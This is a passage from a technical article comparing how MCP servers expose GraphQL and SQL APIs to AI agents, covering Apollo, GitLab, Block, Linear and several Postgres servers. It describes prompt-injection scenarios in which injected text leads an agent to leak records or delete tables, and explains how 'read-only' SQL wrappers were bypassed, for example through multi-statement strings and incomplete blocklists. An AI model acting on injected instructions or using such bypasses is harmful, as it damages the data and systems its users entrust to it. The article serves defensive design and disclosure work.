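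A separate setting controls mutations. With `none`, the default, even stored mutations do not become tools. With `explicit`, agents can run stored mutations but can't write their own. With `all`, the `execute` tool also accepts any mutation that fits the schema. Lawrence stresses that the setting does not add a step where a person approves each call. In `explicit` mode, a person allows a mutation by adding it to the files.

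Apollo GraphQL's guides differ on how to combine these options. *Connect AI Agents to Your GraphQL API Using MCP* describes a common arrangement that uses stored operations for writing and arbitrary queries for reading. *Exercise 3*, part of a training course, suggests turning off `execute` so that the model can't run arbitrary queries.

The mixed arrangement prevents unforeseen mutations. But free queries let the agent use every route through the schema, including any with a missing access check. A single permitted mutation may then be enough to leak what it finds. For example, an injected instruction could make the agent read a private record with its own query and post it with a stored operation for adding public comments. A company that needs free queries can reduce this risk by giving agents a smaller version of the schema, which Apollo calls a contract variant.

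WunderGraph, which makes a rival GraphQL platform, checks the queries that the model writes and refuses to run any for which the token lacks a required scope. This gives those queries some of the protection that Apollo provides for individual tools, but both depend on someone having set the right scopes.

### GitLab's reviewed tools

GitLab also builds agent tools from stored GraphQL operations, but puts more of its own code between the model and the API. GitLab's *MCP GraphQL Integration* requires developers to keep each operation in a file, and an automatic test compares the operation with the schema at build time. If an operation uses a field that no longer exists, the build fails, so the developer learns of the problem before an agent uses the operation. Another check flags operations written directly into program code, which the test would miss.

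Developers write the tool's parameters by hand instead of generating them from the GraphQL operation's variables. The comment tool accepts either the web address of an issue or merge request (GitLab's name for a proposed code change) or its project and number. The tool's code then finds the internal identifier that the GraphQL mutation requires. A model can copy a web address from a user's message more easily than it can find the identifier, and a person can check the address. Before running the operation, GitLab checks the arguments against the input schema and by default rejects any it does not recognise.

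The comment tool also rejects text that contains quick actions, which are commands GitLab lets users put in comments, such as `/close` to close an issue. Without this check, an agent with permission only to comment could change issues through the text it posted. A schema that requires only that the comment be a string can't express this rule.

| | Apollo MCP Server | GitLab's tools |
|---|---|---|
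| Tool parameters | Generated from the operation's variables | Written by hand |
| Operation checked against the API's schema | When the agent calls the tool | During the build |
| Arguments checked | By the API | By the tool, then by the API |
| Destructive label | On for every mutation unless a developer changes it | Set by hand for each tool |
| Operations written by the model | Optional | Rejected in the design |

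GitLab considered and rejected a general proxy that would accept any GraphQL operation from an agent. Its reasons include the risk of unauthorized queries and the lack of limits on query complexity. The proxy's sample code weakens both reasons, because it runs queries through the same function as the stored tools, and that function already enforces the user's permissions and a complexity limit. A proxy would let an agent do what its user can already do through GitLab's GraphQL API.

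GitLab gives a better reason when it considers generating a tool from every operation in the schema, which would expose all mutations to agents instead of only the approved ones. Users may have permission to delete a project but not want an agent to be able to do it. GitLab has left automatic generation open for a later version, so the problem may come up again.

GitLab's permission checks can also mislead an agent. If a token lacks permission for some objects in a list, GitLab may leave them out and still report success. An agent counting open issues would then report too low a number, with no sign that any were missing. Leaving the objects out protects private data, but the tool could at least tell the agent that its results include only objects the token has permission to read.

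### Whether a stored query is a typed tool

`ListOpenIssues` is a typed tool because it performs one named operation and takes only declared parameters. For most purposes, a developer can treat it like a typed tool written in ordinary code. It provides protection similar to that of parameterized SQL, which keeps the command separate from the caller's input.

Not every stored query is as narrow, because a variable can contain a request of its own. Suppose an API has a field called `report` that accepts SQL as text. A developer could store this operation:

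```
query RunReport($sql: String!) {
  report(sql: $sql)
}
```

The operation has a fixed name, one declared parameter and a hash that never changes, so an allowlist would accept it even though it functions as a query tool. Few developers would make this mistake so openly, but a variable that holds a complicated filter is a milder version of it. Even an ordinary comment field can contain commands, as with GitLab's quick actions.

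Variables can also turn parts of a query on and off, because GraphQL lets a developer mark a field to be included only if a variable is true. GitLab uses this to fetch either a project or a group with the same operation. Developers then need one tool instead of two, but a reviewer who approves the operation has to consider every combination that the variables allow.

So besides checking that an operation is on the list, a reviewer should ask what the most harmful valid value of each variable would do. With `owner` and `name`, the operation would list the open issues of another repository that the token can access. With `sql`, it could do anything the database account permits.

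### A permitted deletion of the wrong issue

Even a narrow variable can have the wrong value. Suppose a company gives its agent this stored mutation:

```
mutation DeleteIssue($id: ID!) {
  deleteIssue(input: { issueId: $id }) {
    repository { name }
  }
}
```

A user asks the agent to delete a duplicate bug report. The agent finds two issues with nearly the same title and sends the identifier of the original by mistake. The server deletes the original because the request passes every check: the tool's name is on the list, the identifier is valid, the token has the right scope, and the user may delete issues in that repository.

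An attacker can cause the same mistake deliberately through prompt injection. Lawrence argues that stored operations limit the damage, because an injected instruction can't add an operation the server doesn't offer. But stored operations don't stop an attack that uses a permitted mutation. Lawrence checked Apollo MCP Server against OWASP's list of ten MCP risks and concluded that the server's design alone removes only one of them, command injection, in which a tool's arguments reach a shell. Apollo wrote both the server and this assessment, so it had little reason to understate the protection.

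To catch the wrong identifier, some code has to check the issue before deleting it. A tool like GitLab's could fetch the issue first and stop unless someone had labelled it a duplicate. Apollo MCP Server sends the stored operation straight to the API, so the check would have to be in the API or the agent's client.

The client could also ask the user to confirm the deletion. To be useful, the prompt has to show the issue's title and repository, because an internal identifier means nothing to most people. The stored mutation above returns only the repository's name, and only after the deletion, so the client would need a separate query to get the title.

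### Requests that nobody foresaw

A list of stored queries also fails when the user wants something no developer planned for. If a manager asks which open issues have gone a month without a comment, an agent can't answer from `ListOpenIssues`, which returns only titles and labels. A good agent will explain this, but a worse one may guess from the titles.

How often this happens depends on the work. On SkyServer, an allowlist could have served most of the programs, which repeated the same templates, but it would have blocked much of the astronomers' research. An agent that handles refunds is more like those programs, while one that answers a manager's questions about the business is more like the astronomers.

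Adding many optional filters and fields to each stored query can help cover unforeseen requests, but it makes the tool harder to review and leaves the model to compose more of the request. At some point it is simpler to let the model write the query, as the payments company Block did with its tools for the project tracker Linear.

Facebook's old division between development and production offers a compromise. Developers could let the agent write its own queries on a test system with invented data and log what it sends. They could then review the useful queries and store them as tools for the production agent. Apollo's fast reloading would help, because a new tool could reach agents within a minute of its approval. The company would have to add the approval step itself, since Apollo doesn't include one.

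## Two designs for agents on the same API: Block's Linear server and Linear's own

Linear is an issue tracker that software teams use to record bugs, plan projects and assign work. It has a GraphQL API, and two MCP servers for it have developed in opposite directions. The payments company Block started with typed tools and eventually let the model write its own GraphQL. Linear's own server offers only typed tools and had 84 of them by autumn 2026.

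### From more than thirty tools to two

Block has built more than 60 MCP servers for its employees and describes what it learned in an undated playbook, whose examples are from May 2025. The first version of its Linear server had more than 30 tools, such as `get_issue` and `get_issue_labels`, most of them thin wrappers around a single GraphQL query. To find which issues bob@example.com was working on, an agent had to make four to six calls, depending on how many teams the user belonged to. Block doesn't list the calls, but the agent probably had to look up the user's teams and then fetch each team's issues separately. This was a problem because Block had found that models were weak at planning over many steps.

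In the second version, Block merged tools that read related data. One tool, `get_issue_info`, took an issue's identifier and a category of information (details, comments, labels, subscribers, parent, children or branch name). The model had fewer tools to choose from, but each call still returned one kind of information about one object, so the question about Bob took as many calls as before. GitHub (2025) similarly combined several pull request tools in its own MCP server that October into `pull_request_read`, which has a parameter for the method.

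The latest version has two query tools. `execute_readonly_query` runs GraphQL queries and `execute_mutation_query` runs mutations. Block put Linear's schema and some examples into the model's instructions, and the agent could then answer the question about Bob with one call. Slightly simplified, the query is:

```
query {
  issues(filter: { assignee: { email: { eq: "bob@example.com" } } }) {
    nodes {
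      title
      project { name }
    }
  }
}
```

Block's example also shows how a valid query can fail to answer the question. The filter selects every issue assigned to Bob, including finished ones, and the query doesn't fetch each issue's status, so the agent can't remove the finished ones afterwards. The query also doesn't check whether there are more results on another page.

Block reports only one result, a drop from four calls to one. That is a real saving, but Block published no error rates, token totals or running times, and no record of whether the mutation tool ever made a harmful change. The example also favours a query language, because the answer requires following links between users, teams and issues.

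Block made the same change to its Google Calendar server, but used SQL. With the original tools, the agent could not answer questions such as how many meetings someone had last month. Block now copies calendar events into tables in DuckDB, a small database program, and gives the agent a tool that runs any SQL on them. It also added functions for common tasks. One, `free_slots`, takes a list of people and a date range and returns the times when everyone is free. It works much like a typed tool inside the query tool, so the model doesn't have to write the hardest part of the SQL.

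### One level of risk per tool

Goose, Block's agent program, lets users set each tool to "Always Allow", "Allow Once" or "Denied". Block therefore advises developers to give each tool a single level of risk, either read-only or not. If one tool can both look up an issue and change it, a user can't allow lookups without also allowing changes.

The two query tools follow this rule, and a user can let an agent read freely while still approving every write. But the rule has only two levels, and the upper one covers very different actions. Both of these mutations would go to `execute_mutation_query`:

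```
mutation {
  commentCreate(input: { issueId: "LIN-123", body: "Fixed" }) {
    success
  }
}

mutation {
  issueDelete(id: "LIN-123") {
    success
  }
}
```

A user who chooses "Always Allow" so that the agent can post comments has also allowed it to delete issues. With "Allow Once", the user has to read the GraphQL each time to see what the request will do, and a single request can contain several mutations. The tool could instead parse each request, look up its mutations in a table of risks, and ask for confirmation only before the dangerous ones. But someone would have to update that table as Linear added mutations, which is much of the work that query tools were supposed to save.

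Even the separation of reads from writes needs enforcement. The description of `execute_readonly_query` includes an instruction to send read-only queries, but this can't stop the model from sending a mutation. The tool has to reject mutations itself or use a token that can't write. According to Linear's *MCP server* documentation, a client that requests only the `read` scope receives a token that can't reach the write APIs. Such a token is safer than a check in the tool because it still blocks writes if the check has a bug.

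To save tokens, some developers ignore Block's rule. Pkg Stats' *streamlinear* describes a Linear server with one tool and seven actions, including searching, creating, updating and running raw GraphQL. The tool's definition takes about 500 tokens, compared with roughly 17,000 for Linear's own server at the time. But if a client asks for permission tool by tool, allowing the agent to search also allows it to change anything its API token permits.

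### Linear's typed tools

Linear (2025) launched its official server on 1 May 2025, with tools for finding, creating and updating issues, projects, comments and other objects. Lea, in *The Linear Team Made a Good MCP*, counted 23 tools later that year. The tools already differed from the GraphQL API. Filtering issues by assignee in GraphQL requires three nested objects, as in the query above, while Linear's `list_issues` tool took a plain `assigneeId`.

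The agent still had to find that identifier. In one of Lea's examples, a developer asks for a new issue assigned to Sarah, and the agent makes three calls to look up Sarah, the team and a label, then a fourth to create the issue.

Linear has since moved these lookups into the tools. Scalekit, which connects agents to other companies' MCP servers, lists 84 tools, including one that Linear added in October 2026. In this list, `save_issue` accepts names for the assignee, team and labels, so creating Sarah's issue takes one call. So does the question about Bob, because `list_issues` now accepts an email address:

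```
{
  "assignee": "bob@example.com",
  "state": "started",
  "fields": ["title", "project"]
}
```

This call can leave out finished issues, and the agent can use `fields` to choose what it gets back, much as in GraphQL. Block's four to six calls were therefore a weakness of its first set of tools rather than of typed tools in general. Block partly acknowledges this in its playbook, where it criticises both early versions for mirroring API endpoints.

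| Server | Tools | Calls to find Bob's issues | What a user can approve separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, first version | More than 30 | 4 to 6 | Each operation |
| Block, second version | Fewer, with reads grouped | No improvement | Each group of reads |
| Block, latest version | 2 | 1 | All reading, or all writing |
| Linear, autumn 2026 | 84 | 1 | Each tool, though several can both create and overwrite |

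Typed tools still limit the questions an agent can answer easily. `list_issues` can filter for issues updated after a given date, but not for issues last updated before it. To find open issues that haven't been updated for a month, an agent has to fetch all the open issues and compare the dates itself.

Linear also has to add each new ability by hand. Linear's *Coding sessions on mobile* (2026) records that it added tools for managing software releases in July 2026. The September and October entries in Linear's *Stacked pull requests* (2026) include two new fields in the team tools and a new tool for listing customer requests. An agent with Block's tools can use a new field or mutation as soon as it appears in the API and the model has seen the updated schema. However, this means an agent can use a new mutation without anyone at Block having decided that agents should have it.

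Linear's documentation doesn't explain why the company chose typed tools, and describes the server only as a "simple and secure way" to reach Linear data. One likely reason is that Linear can't know which agent or model will connect. In *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025), which draws on replies from 46 engineers, the head of the software company Prefect observes that public servers have to suit the least capable clients, while a company that controls both the server and the client can build for the client it uses. Block's employees have Goose, and Block's developers know how it handles approvals.

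Typed tools can also make incorrect changes. Until May 2026, if a model sent a list of labels as a JSON string instead of a list, Linear's server could silently remove the existing labels. It also ignored parameters it didn't recognise, so a model that misspelled one could proceed as if the change had gone through. Linear fixed both faults, according to its *Code Intelligence* (2026). GraphQL servers routinely reject unknown arguments, so Linear's tools had lost a protection that its API already provided. But Linear could fix the faults once for every customer, whereas users of a query tool depend on each model to write its mutations correctly.

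### What an administrator can block

Linear's server has six deletion tools, which cover attachments, comments, customers, customer requests, comments on code changes, and status updates. It has none for issues, projects or teams. A prompt injection therefore can't make an agent delete a project through this server, though it could still make the agent cancel the project or overwrite its description.

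Separate tools let a client ask for confirmation before `delete_comment` but not before `list_comments`. This control has become somewhat less precise as Linear's list of tools has grown. In 2025, `create_issue` and `update_issue` were separate tools, but `save_issue` now does both and is labeled destructive. A user who always allows `save_issue` so that an agent can report bugs also lets the agent overwrite existing issues.

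The labels don't always match the likely harm. `save_comment` is labeled destructive, while `merge_diff`, which merges a code change, has only the milder "write" label. This fits MCP's definition of destructive, since editing a comment overwrites text, but a bad merge could do far more damage than a bad comment.

Linear's own credentials give coarser control. When users connect, they can choose read-only access or limit the connection to certain teams, and a separate server address offers only read-only tools. But SecureAuth, a security company, explains that the `write` scope covers creating, updating and deleting together. An administrator who wants agents to comment but not delete has to write rules about tool names.

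Such rules go out of date. *Linear MCP server*, LiteLLM's guide to connecting Linear through a gateway, includes a sample configuration that blocks five tools, including `create_issue` and `update_project`. None of these names appears in the newer list of 84, so it would no longer block anything. LiteLLM warns that Linear can rename tools without notice and that an outdated entry fails silently, and it recommends the read-only address instead.

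SecureAuth suggests matching tool names by pattern, which still works after some renaming. To make access read-only, it denies every tool whose name begins with `save_`, `create_` or `delete_`, along with one upload tool. With the newer list of tools, agents could still use `merge_diff` and approve code changes with `submit_diff_review`, because SecureAuth by default allows any call that no rule matches. A list of permitted tools is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because if Linear renames a permitted tool, the agent stops working and someone notices.

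### Discovery, small responses and fewer tools

Block and Linear made their choices during a wider argument, in 2025 and 2026, over whether GraphQL suits agents. Its supporters start with discovery, which Spalding lists as the first advantage on the GraphQL Foundation's site but doesn't support with measurements. The consultant Schmidt had put GraphQL aside as too slow, too complicated and too easy to turn into a security problem, but now thinks agents may revive it as a layer beneath MCP servers (*GraphQL Comeback Because of AI?*, 2026). Schmidt writes that if a REST API has no up-to-date description, an agent has to search the web and read source code to find out how to call it.

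But an MCP server already describes its tools, and a provider can make a long list of them searchable without a query language. A preview version of Atlassian's MCP server, documented in June 2026, declares a small set of common tools. For everything else, the agent uses the `discover` tool to find an operation and the `execute` tool to run it.

The case for small responses is stronger. Schmidt gives the example of a user record with 40 fields, of which the agent needs two. The other 38 stay in the agent's context (the text the model reads at each step), raising the cost of every later call and leaving less room for useful material. Lea saw this in Linear's server, where `list_users` returned picture URLs and timestamps to an agent that only needed to assign an issue.

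GraphQL solves this, but typed tools can too, for example with a parameter like Linear's `fields`. Glama's *linear-mcp-lean* describes a small independent server that keeps Linear's tool names and cuts the data it returns to about a third. Some developers report that putting GraphQL in front of REST tools reduces token use by 70 to 80%, but a comparison with tools that return records like Schmidt's, with forty fields, overstates the benefit of adding GraphQL to well-designed tools.

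The third argument concerns the number of tools. Derks's 2026 IBM conference talk, *Simplifying MCP Tool Sprawl With GraphQL*, describes companies that build a separate MCP server for every internal API, each with its own login and versions. Derks proposes combining the APIs into one GraphQL API behind a single MCP server.

Many clients load every tool's definition at the start of a session, even those the agent won't use. Lea found that the definitions of Linear's 23 tools took 17,300 tokens, or 8.6% of the model's context. Linear (2026) announced in February that better tool documentation had reduced token use. According to linctl, a rival command-line tool, the definitions of 47 tools took 13,600 tokens in compact form or 20,300 with indentation in July. At the same average length, definitions for 84 tools would take about 24,000 to 36,000 tokens.

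Query tools have short definitions, but the model also needs to know the schema. Block first put the schema in the instructions and later suggested a separate tool that fetches it once per session. That saves tokens in sessions that don't use Linear. When a session does use Linear, the agent still has to read the schema, which for a large API can easily take more tokens than a few dozen tool definitions.

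### Old weaknesses with a new caller

tianpan.co's *GraphQL Finally Found Its Client, and It Isn't Human* accepts most of these benefits but argues that agents make GraphQL's old problems worse. A model doesn't know which queries are expensive, and on its first day it may take a path through the data that nobody has checked for missing permissions. The article's solution is to let a model compose queries during development and have people review them before release, as with Apollo's stored operations.

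Schmidt, by contrast, sees GraphQL's ability to check access field by field as an advantage. A company could let an agent read a customer's email address but not the rest of the record, a restriction many REST APIs can't express. Schmidt concedes that the rules for any field can be wrong, but expects AI to write them. This would reduce the work, but someone would still have to test the rules, since the leaks at Saleor and HackerOne came from rules that looked complete until a caller found the gap.

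How much of this criticism applies depends on who runs the API. Block's agents send their queries to Linear, which already accepts GraphQL from outside developers and so has to limit heavy queries and check permissions anyway. If each employee signs in with their own account, the main risk to Block is that an agent misuses rights the employee already has.

A company that opens its internal GraphQL API to agents faces all these problems, often with an API that only its own apps have used. The travel company GetYourGuide has put an MCP server over its GraphQL gateway so that customer care staff can ask how many people a booking includes or whether it has had refunds. It told Orosz and Nilsson that early tests went well and that it planned to cover more kinds of work. Such questions are predictable enough for typed tools, so GetYourGuide could expand the service for some time without letting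 a model write queries.

### How accurately models write GraphQL

Both sides assume that models can write correct GraphQL, but the published measurements vary widely. In *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026), a model given a schema and a request in English wrote a correct query about 20% of the time. Better prompts raised this to 27%, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised it to about 48% with 10,000 examples. Another version of the model reached 96%. People wrote most of the examples by hand, which took about 1,200 hours, so few companies could do the same for their own schema.

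The study's results on one task ranged from 20% to 96%, which is too wide to predict how well an agent would do with Linear's API. The study also dates from April 2026, before the strongest current models were released. Those models write code far better than their predecessors and would probably start well above 20%.

*Adaptations of AI models for querying the LandMatrix database in natural language* (2024) compared GraphQL with REST on a database of land deals, using the open models Llama3, Mixtral and Codestral. The models produced valid GraphQL requests more easily than valid REST requests, but the valid REST requests had more accurate filters. The models may have produced valid REST requests only for the easier questions, which could by itself explain the more accurate filters.

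*text2ql* (Kumar, 2026) presents a program that writes both SQL and GraphQL, but its accuracy figures come from 50 questions in each of two SQL benchmarks. When the program used a language model, between 84% and 91% of its queries gave the right result. Showing the model the schema raised the share of queries that exactly matched the reference query by 18.4 percentage points. This supports Block's decision to give its model the schema, to the extent that a result for SQL carries over to GraphQL.

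These figures are all for reads, but Block's second tool also lets the model write mutations. An agent can often recover from a mistake that the server rejects. One engineer told Orosz and Nilsson that an agent using Linear's typed tools "often gets the parameters wrong, but then retries with corrections". If the server accepts the mistake, the agent gets no error to correct, and if the call was a mutation, the data has already changed.

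## SQL tools that were meant to be read-only: Postgres servers for agents

A developer who worries that an agent will make harmful changes to a database can give it a read-only tool. Many MCP servers for SQL databases offer one, usually named something like `query` or `read_query`, which accepts any SQL the model writes as long as it doesn't change the database. This restriction has proved hard to enforce, and researchers repeatedly found ways around it in 2025 and 2026.

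### From form fields to whole statements

Web programmers faced a similar problem decades earlier with SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website has a box where customers enter an order number. A carelessly written program pastes the customer's text onto the end of `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id =` and sends the result to the database. If the customer types a number followed by more SQL, the database runs that too and may return every order in the table.

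To prevent this, programmers use a parameterized statement:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = $1
```

The program sends the order number separately from the SQL statement. The database parses the statement before it handles the number, so it treats whatever the customer typed as a plain value.

A SQL query tool lacks this protection because the model writes the whole statement, so there is no fixed command to protect. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) notes that running arbitrary SQL from user input would count as an injection flaw in an ordinary application, but agents often need tools this open. The server then has to limit what the statement can do in some other way.

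### How the reference server's wrapper failed

In November 2024, Anthropic released a reference MCP server for Postgres, a widely used open-source database. An agent could use it to list tables, inspect their columns and run queries.

The server relied on Postgres's read-only transactions. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and in a read-only one, Postgres returns an error for any statement that would change or delete a table. For each query, the server took a database connection from a shared pool, started a read-only transaction, and sent the model's SQL. It then rolled the transaction back and returned the connection to the pool.

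The server was vulnerable because its driver, the library that carries SQL from the program to the database, accepted several statements in one string. The first statement could end the read-only transaction, and the rest could then do anything the database account permitted, including deleting all the tables. The server's rollback undid nothing because the transaction had already ended. In Datadog's example, a user asks a customer service chatbot to run such a string as part of a supposed database migration.

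Datadog advises operators to use a database account with few privileges, but found that this did not fully solve the problem. The server returned each connection to the pool with any settings the SQL had changed still in place. An attacker with no right to change data could end the transaction and set the query time limit to one millisecond. Longer queries on that connection would then fail, even for other users, until the connection had been idle for ten seconds and the server dropped it.

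The repaired server sends the model's SQL as a prepared statement, the mechanism behind parameterized statements, even though it has no parameters. Postgres allows only one statement in a prepared statement, so a model can still send the command that ends the transaction but cannot put another command after it. The server also closes the connection after every call, which discards any changed settings.

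| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw through HackerOne |
| 1 April 2025 | A Datadog engineer, unaware of the first report, sends another with a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | The engineer sends the patch to Zed Industries, which maintains its own version and releases the fix that day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes the source code and archives the server |
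| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic's server is officially deprecated |
| 21 August 2025 | Datadog publishes its study |

Anthropic fixed the source code six months after the first report, but by August it had not released the fix in the package that people installed. The faulty version still had about 21,000 downloads a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and another 1,000 from Docker Hub. Automated builds may account for many of these, so the number of affected databases is unknown. But retiring a server does little for people whose configuration files already name it.

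### The same weakness in other servers

ExecuteAutomation's server had a simpler check, accepting any text that began with `SELECT`, SQL's command for reading. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives two reasons why this fails. The driver accepted further statements after the first, as in Anthropic's server. Even a single `SELECT` can also call functions, some of which change data or cut off another user's query. A driver that accepts only one statement would fix only the first problem.

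ProxySQL, a program that passes queries from applications to MySQL databases, had a read-only tool that checked the first word of each query and compared the query against a list of forbidden terms. Sawicki showed that the tool could still rename a table, because the connection accepted a second statement and the list did not cover renaming.

Akamai, a network and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and reported flaws in three database servers. The one for Apache Pinot checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, and anyone who could reach it over the web could use it without logging in. The one for Apache Doris ran each query through a validator, but first it pasted the database-name parameter in front of the query without checking it. The validator read only the first part of the combined text, so an attacker could put whole SQL statements into that parameter.

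Postgres MCP Pro analysed the SQL much more thoroughly. In its restricted mode, it parsed each statement into a tree and compared the functions with a list of permitted ones. But SQL lets a caller put a function where a table's name would normally go. According to a report on GitHub, the parser gave such calls a different label, and the server never compared their names with the list. A caller could therefore read files on the database's machine. The server also used a read-only transaction, but this did not prevent the reads because reading a file does not change a table. In September 2026, Forkast advised operators not to rely on the restricted mode as a security boundary against SQL from agents.

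That month, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed two flaws in the Postgres server from AWS Labs, its collection of open-source projects. The server enforced its read-only mode with a list of forbidden SQL. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) explains that the list was incomplete, so crafted SQL could change data. HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* reports that the list missed a built-in function that changes settings, and that the fix had been available since 25 June, ten weeks before the announcement.

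The second flaw could do more damage. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), SQL sent in the default read-only mode could run operating-system commands on the machine that ran the database. The flaw affected only databases that customers ran themselves, and only if the server's account was a superuser or had the specific right to run programs. A read-only transaction would not have stopped these commands, because Postgres counts exporting rows to another program as reading.

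An attacker could exploit either flaw without access to the AWS Labs server by planting the SQL in content that the server would process when a legitimate user worked with it, for example through a prompt injection. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws.

The broadest review is *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, a talk that the penetration tester Hildebrand (2026) gave in Germany in September. Hildebrand examined 19 SQL servers advertised as read-only and found vulnerabilities in 18, each within half an hour. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, summarizes an earlier written series in which Hildebrand described 14 vulnerable servers, including the MariaDB database's official server. Vivek groups the flaws by cause: incomplete lists of forbidden commands, statements hidden behind or inside apparently harmless ones, and tool arguments pasted into SQL.

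A failure rate of 18 in 19 is too high to blame on a few careless developers. The servers used a SQL statement's text, or a wrapper around it, to determine what the statement would do, which is hard to get right.

### What a server can know before it runs a request

It is easier in GraphQL and harder still in a shell. Suppose a shop has code that looks up the delivery status of an order. An agent could call that code in three ways:

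```
GraphQL:  query { order(id: 512) { deliveryStatus } }
SQL:      SELECT delivery_status(512);
Shell:    sh delivery_status.sh 512
```

A GraphQL server can match this query to the schema and list every resolver the query may run and the arguments it contains. The query can't define a function, run a loop or build another query while it runs. A GraphQL document may contain several operations, but the server runs only the one the caller selects, so a caller can't run a second operation by adding it after a harmless query, which is how Anthropic's wrapper was bypassed. If every list has a maximum length, the server can also calculate an upper limit on the work, as GitHub does.

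The query's text doesn't show whether the resolver for `deliveryStatus` does something like write to a database or send an email. But the provider chose every resolver in the schema, so its programmers can review each one and list the fields that have side effects. A filter then only needs to check the query's field names against that list.

A SQL parser can also list the names in a statement, but those names are less informative. To find out what `delivery_status` does, a filter has to look up its definition in the database. The function may call other functions, or build new SQL from text and run it. Postgres functions can be written in general-purpose languages such as Python, and in some of these languages they can access the network and the server's files. What looks like a table may be a view, which is a stored query that can call functions. The same name may refer to different functions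 depending on the session's settings.

A filter can avoid much of this by permitting only a few reviewed functions. It must still recognise every place where SQL allows a function call, which Postgres MCP Pro failed to do, and interpret every statement exactly as the database will. New versions of the database may add syntax that the filter doesn't handle.

Postgres can enforce more while it runs the statement. If the function `delivery_status` tries to update a table during a read-only transaction, Postgres rejects the update, however deeply it is nested. A read-only transaction doesn't prevent effects outside the tables, such as ending another user's session.

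The text of a shell command may reveal almost nothing about what the command will do. The command above runs a script, which may have changed since anyone last read it. The script can download another program and run it. Even common tools for searching or archiving files have options that start other programs. No general method can determine in advance what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it will finish.

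An operator can make a shell predictable by permitting only a few commands with fixed forms, but these are then effectively typed tools. To allow anything broader, the operator has to restrict the process that runs the command, for example by giving it a separate user account, access to only a few files and no network connection. Similarly, for SQL, the operator has to restrict the database account that runs the statement.

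### A database role with few privileges

AWS recommends this as the strongest control for both flaws. The server should connect through its own Postgres role, which is a database account, "so that the database itself enforces the boundary". A shop could create one for a support agent like this:

```
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO support_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO support_agent;
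GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA support
  TO support_agent;
ALTER ROLE support_agent
  SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

In Postgres, a schema is a named group of tables. The role may connect to the shop's database and read the tables in the `support` schema. If a statement to delete orders gets past the server's filter, Postgres checks the role's privileges and rejects it, even if the statement came second in a string or followed a command that ended the transaction. The last command makes every transaction read-only by default, as AWS also advises, but a session can change that setting, so the missing privileges protect the data more firmly. AWS keeps its list of forbidden SQL as a second barrier.

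Vivek writes that a role with only `SELECT` privileges can't change data, no matter what SQL it runs. That is nearly true, but functions are again the exception. By default, any Postgres role may call a newly created function, and a programmer can make a function run with its owner's privileges. If such a function cancels an order, the support agent can cancel orders by calling it. The operator therefore has to check which functions the role can run, as well as its privileges on tables.

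A read-only role can still read everything in the tables it can access, so limiting the agent to one customer's rows requires row-level security or a narrower tool. The database software may also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Researcher Demonstrates Database RCE Exploits Affecting PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle* (2026) reports that a researcher demonstrated attacks that run code through several database systems, though nobody had observed such attacks in practice.

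Few MCP servers encourage restricted roles. In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. They sorted database operations into reading, writing and administration, and compared the access specified in each server's setup instructions with the operations its code appeared to perform. In 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of access than the code needed. Forty-seven specified a superuser or all privileges, although 31 of these contained only commands to read and add rows. One recommended a superuser account to read three tables.

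The 81.5% figure may overstate the excess, because Ma and colleagues judged need by the operations visible in the code and did not count queries that arrive only at runtime. A server that passes on whatever SQL the model generates may have little SQL in its own code, yet some of its users will want it to change data. The requests for superuser accounts are harder to justify, because hardly any agent needs to manage the whole database system.

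In a demonstration, the researchers gave a supposedly read-only analytics server an administrator's credential. Text planted in the agent's context then led the agent to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database's log recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account, with no sign that the server was meant to be read-only.

Shared accounts cause a related problem. If a reporting server and a maintenance server use the same credential, the reporting server has every privilege the maintenance server needs. Ma and colleagues' system, MAP, sets a maximum access level for each server process (reading, writing or administration). It runs on the host machine, outside the server, and blocks SQL above that level before it reaches the database. In tests, it added an average of 28 microseconds per query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%.

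MAP suits companies that can't easily change a shared account. But it assumes that the MCP server and the database are on the same machine, and it has to classify each statement by its text, so it can miss a write hidden in a function call. Ma and colleagues call a separate role for each server "a strong baseline", and most companies should start with that.

### Parameterized SQL as an agent tool

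Developers can also bring back the parameterized statement. In Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source MCP server, they write the SQL in a configuration file and declare its parameters. Google's *postgres-sql* gives this example, for a tool called `search_flights_by_number`:

```
SELECT * FROM flights
WHERE airline = $1
AND flight_number = $2
LIMIT 10
```

The model supplies an airline code and a flight number. It can't read another table, remove the ten-row limit or add a second statement. The tool works much like Apollo's stored GraphQL operations and shares their weakness, since the model can still supply a permitted value that is wrong.

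Ordinary parameters can supply values but not table or column names. For those, the Toolbox offers template parameters, which it pastes into the statement before the database prepares it. Google's example is a tool that lists the contents of any table the model names. Google warns that such tools are more vulnerable to SQL injection and recommends ordinary parameters instead. A developer who uses a template to avoid writing five similar tools may recreate the flaw from the shop's order box. Apache Doris's server had essentially the same flaw in how it handled the database name.

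A safer compromise is to let the model choose from approved names. Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* describes tools with parameters for columns, functions and lists of values. The server validates these parameters before it builds the SQL. A model could group sales by region or by month with one tool, but could not use a column the developer left out.

Google also offers agents open SQL. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a tool for Cloud SQL databases that accepts several statements separated by semicolons. Because this is a documented feature, an operator who wants read-only access has to restrict the account's privileges.

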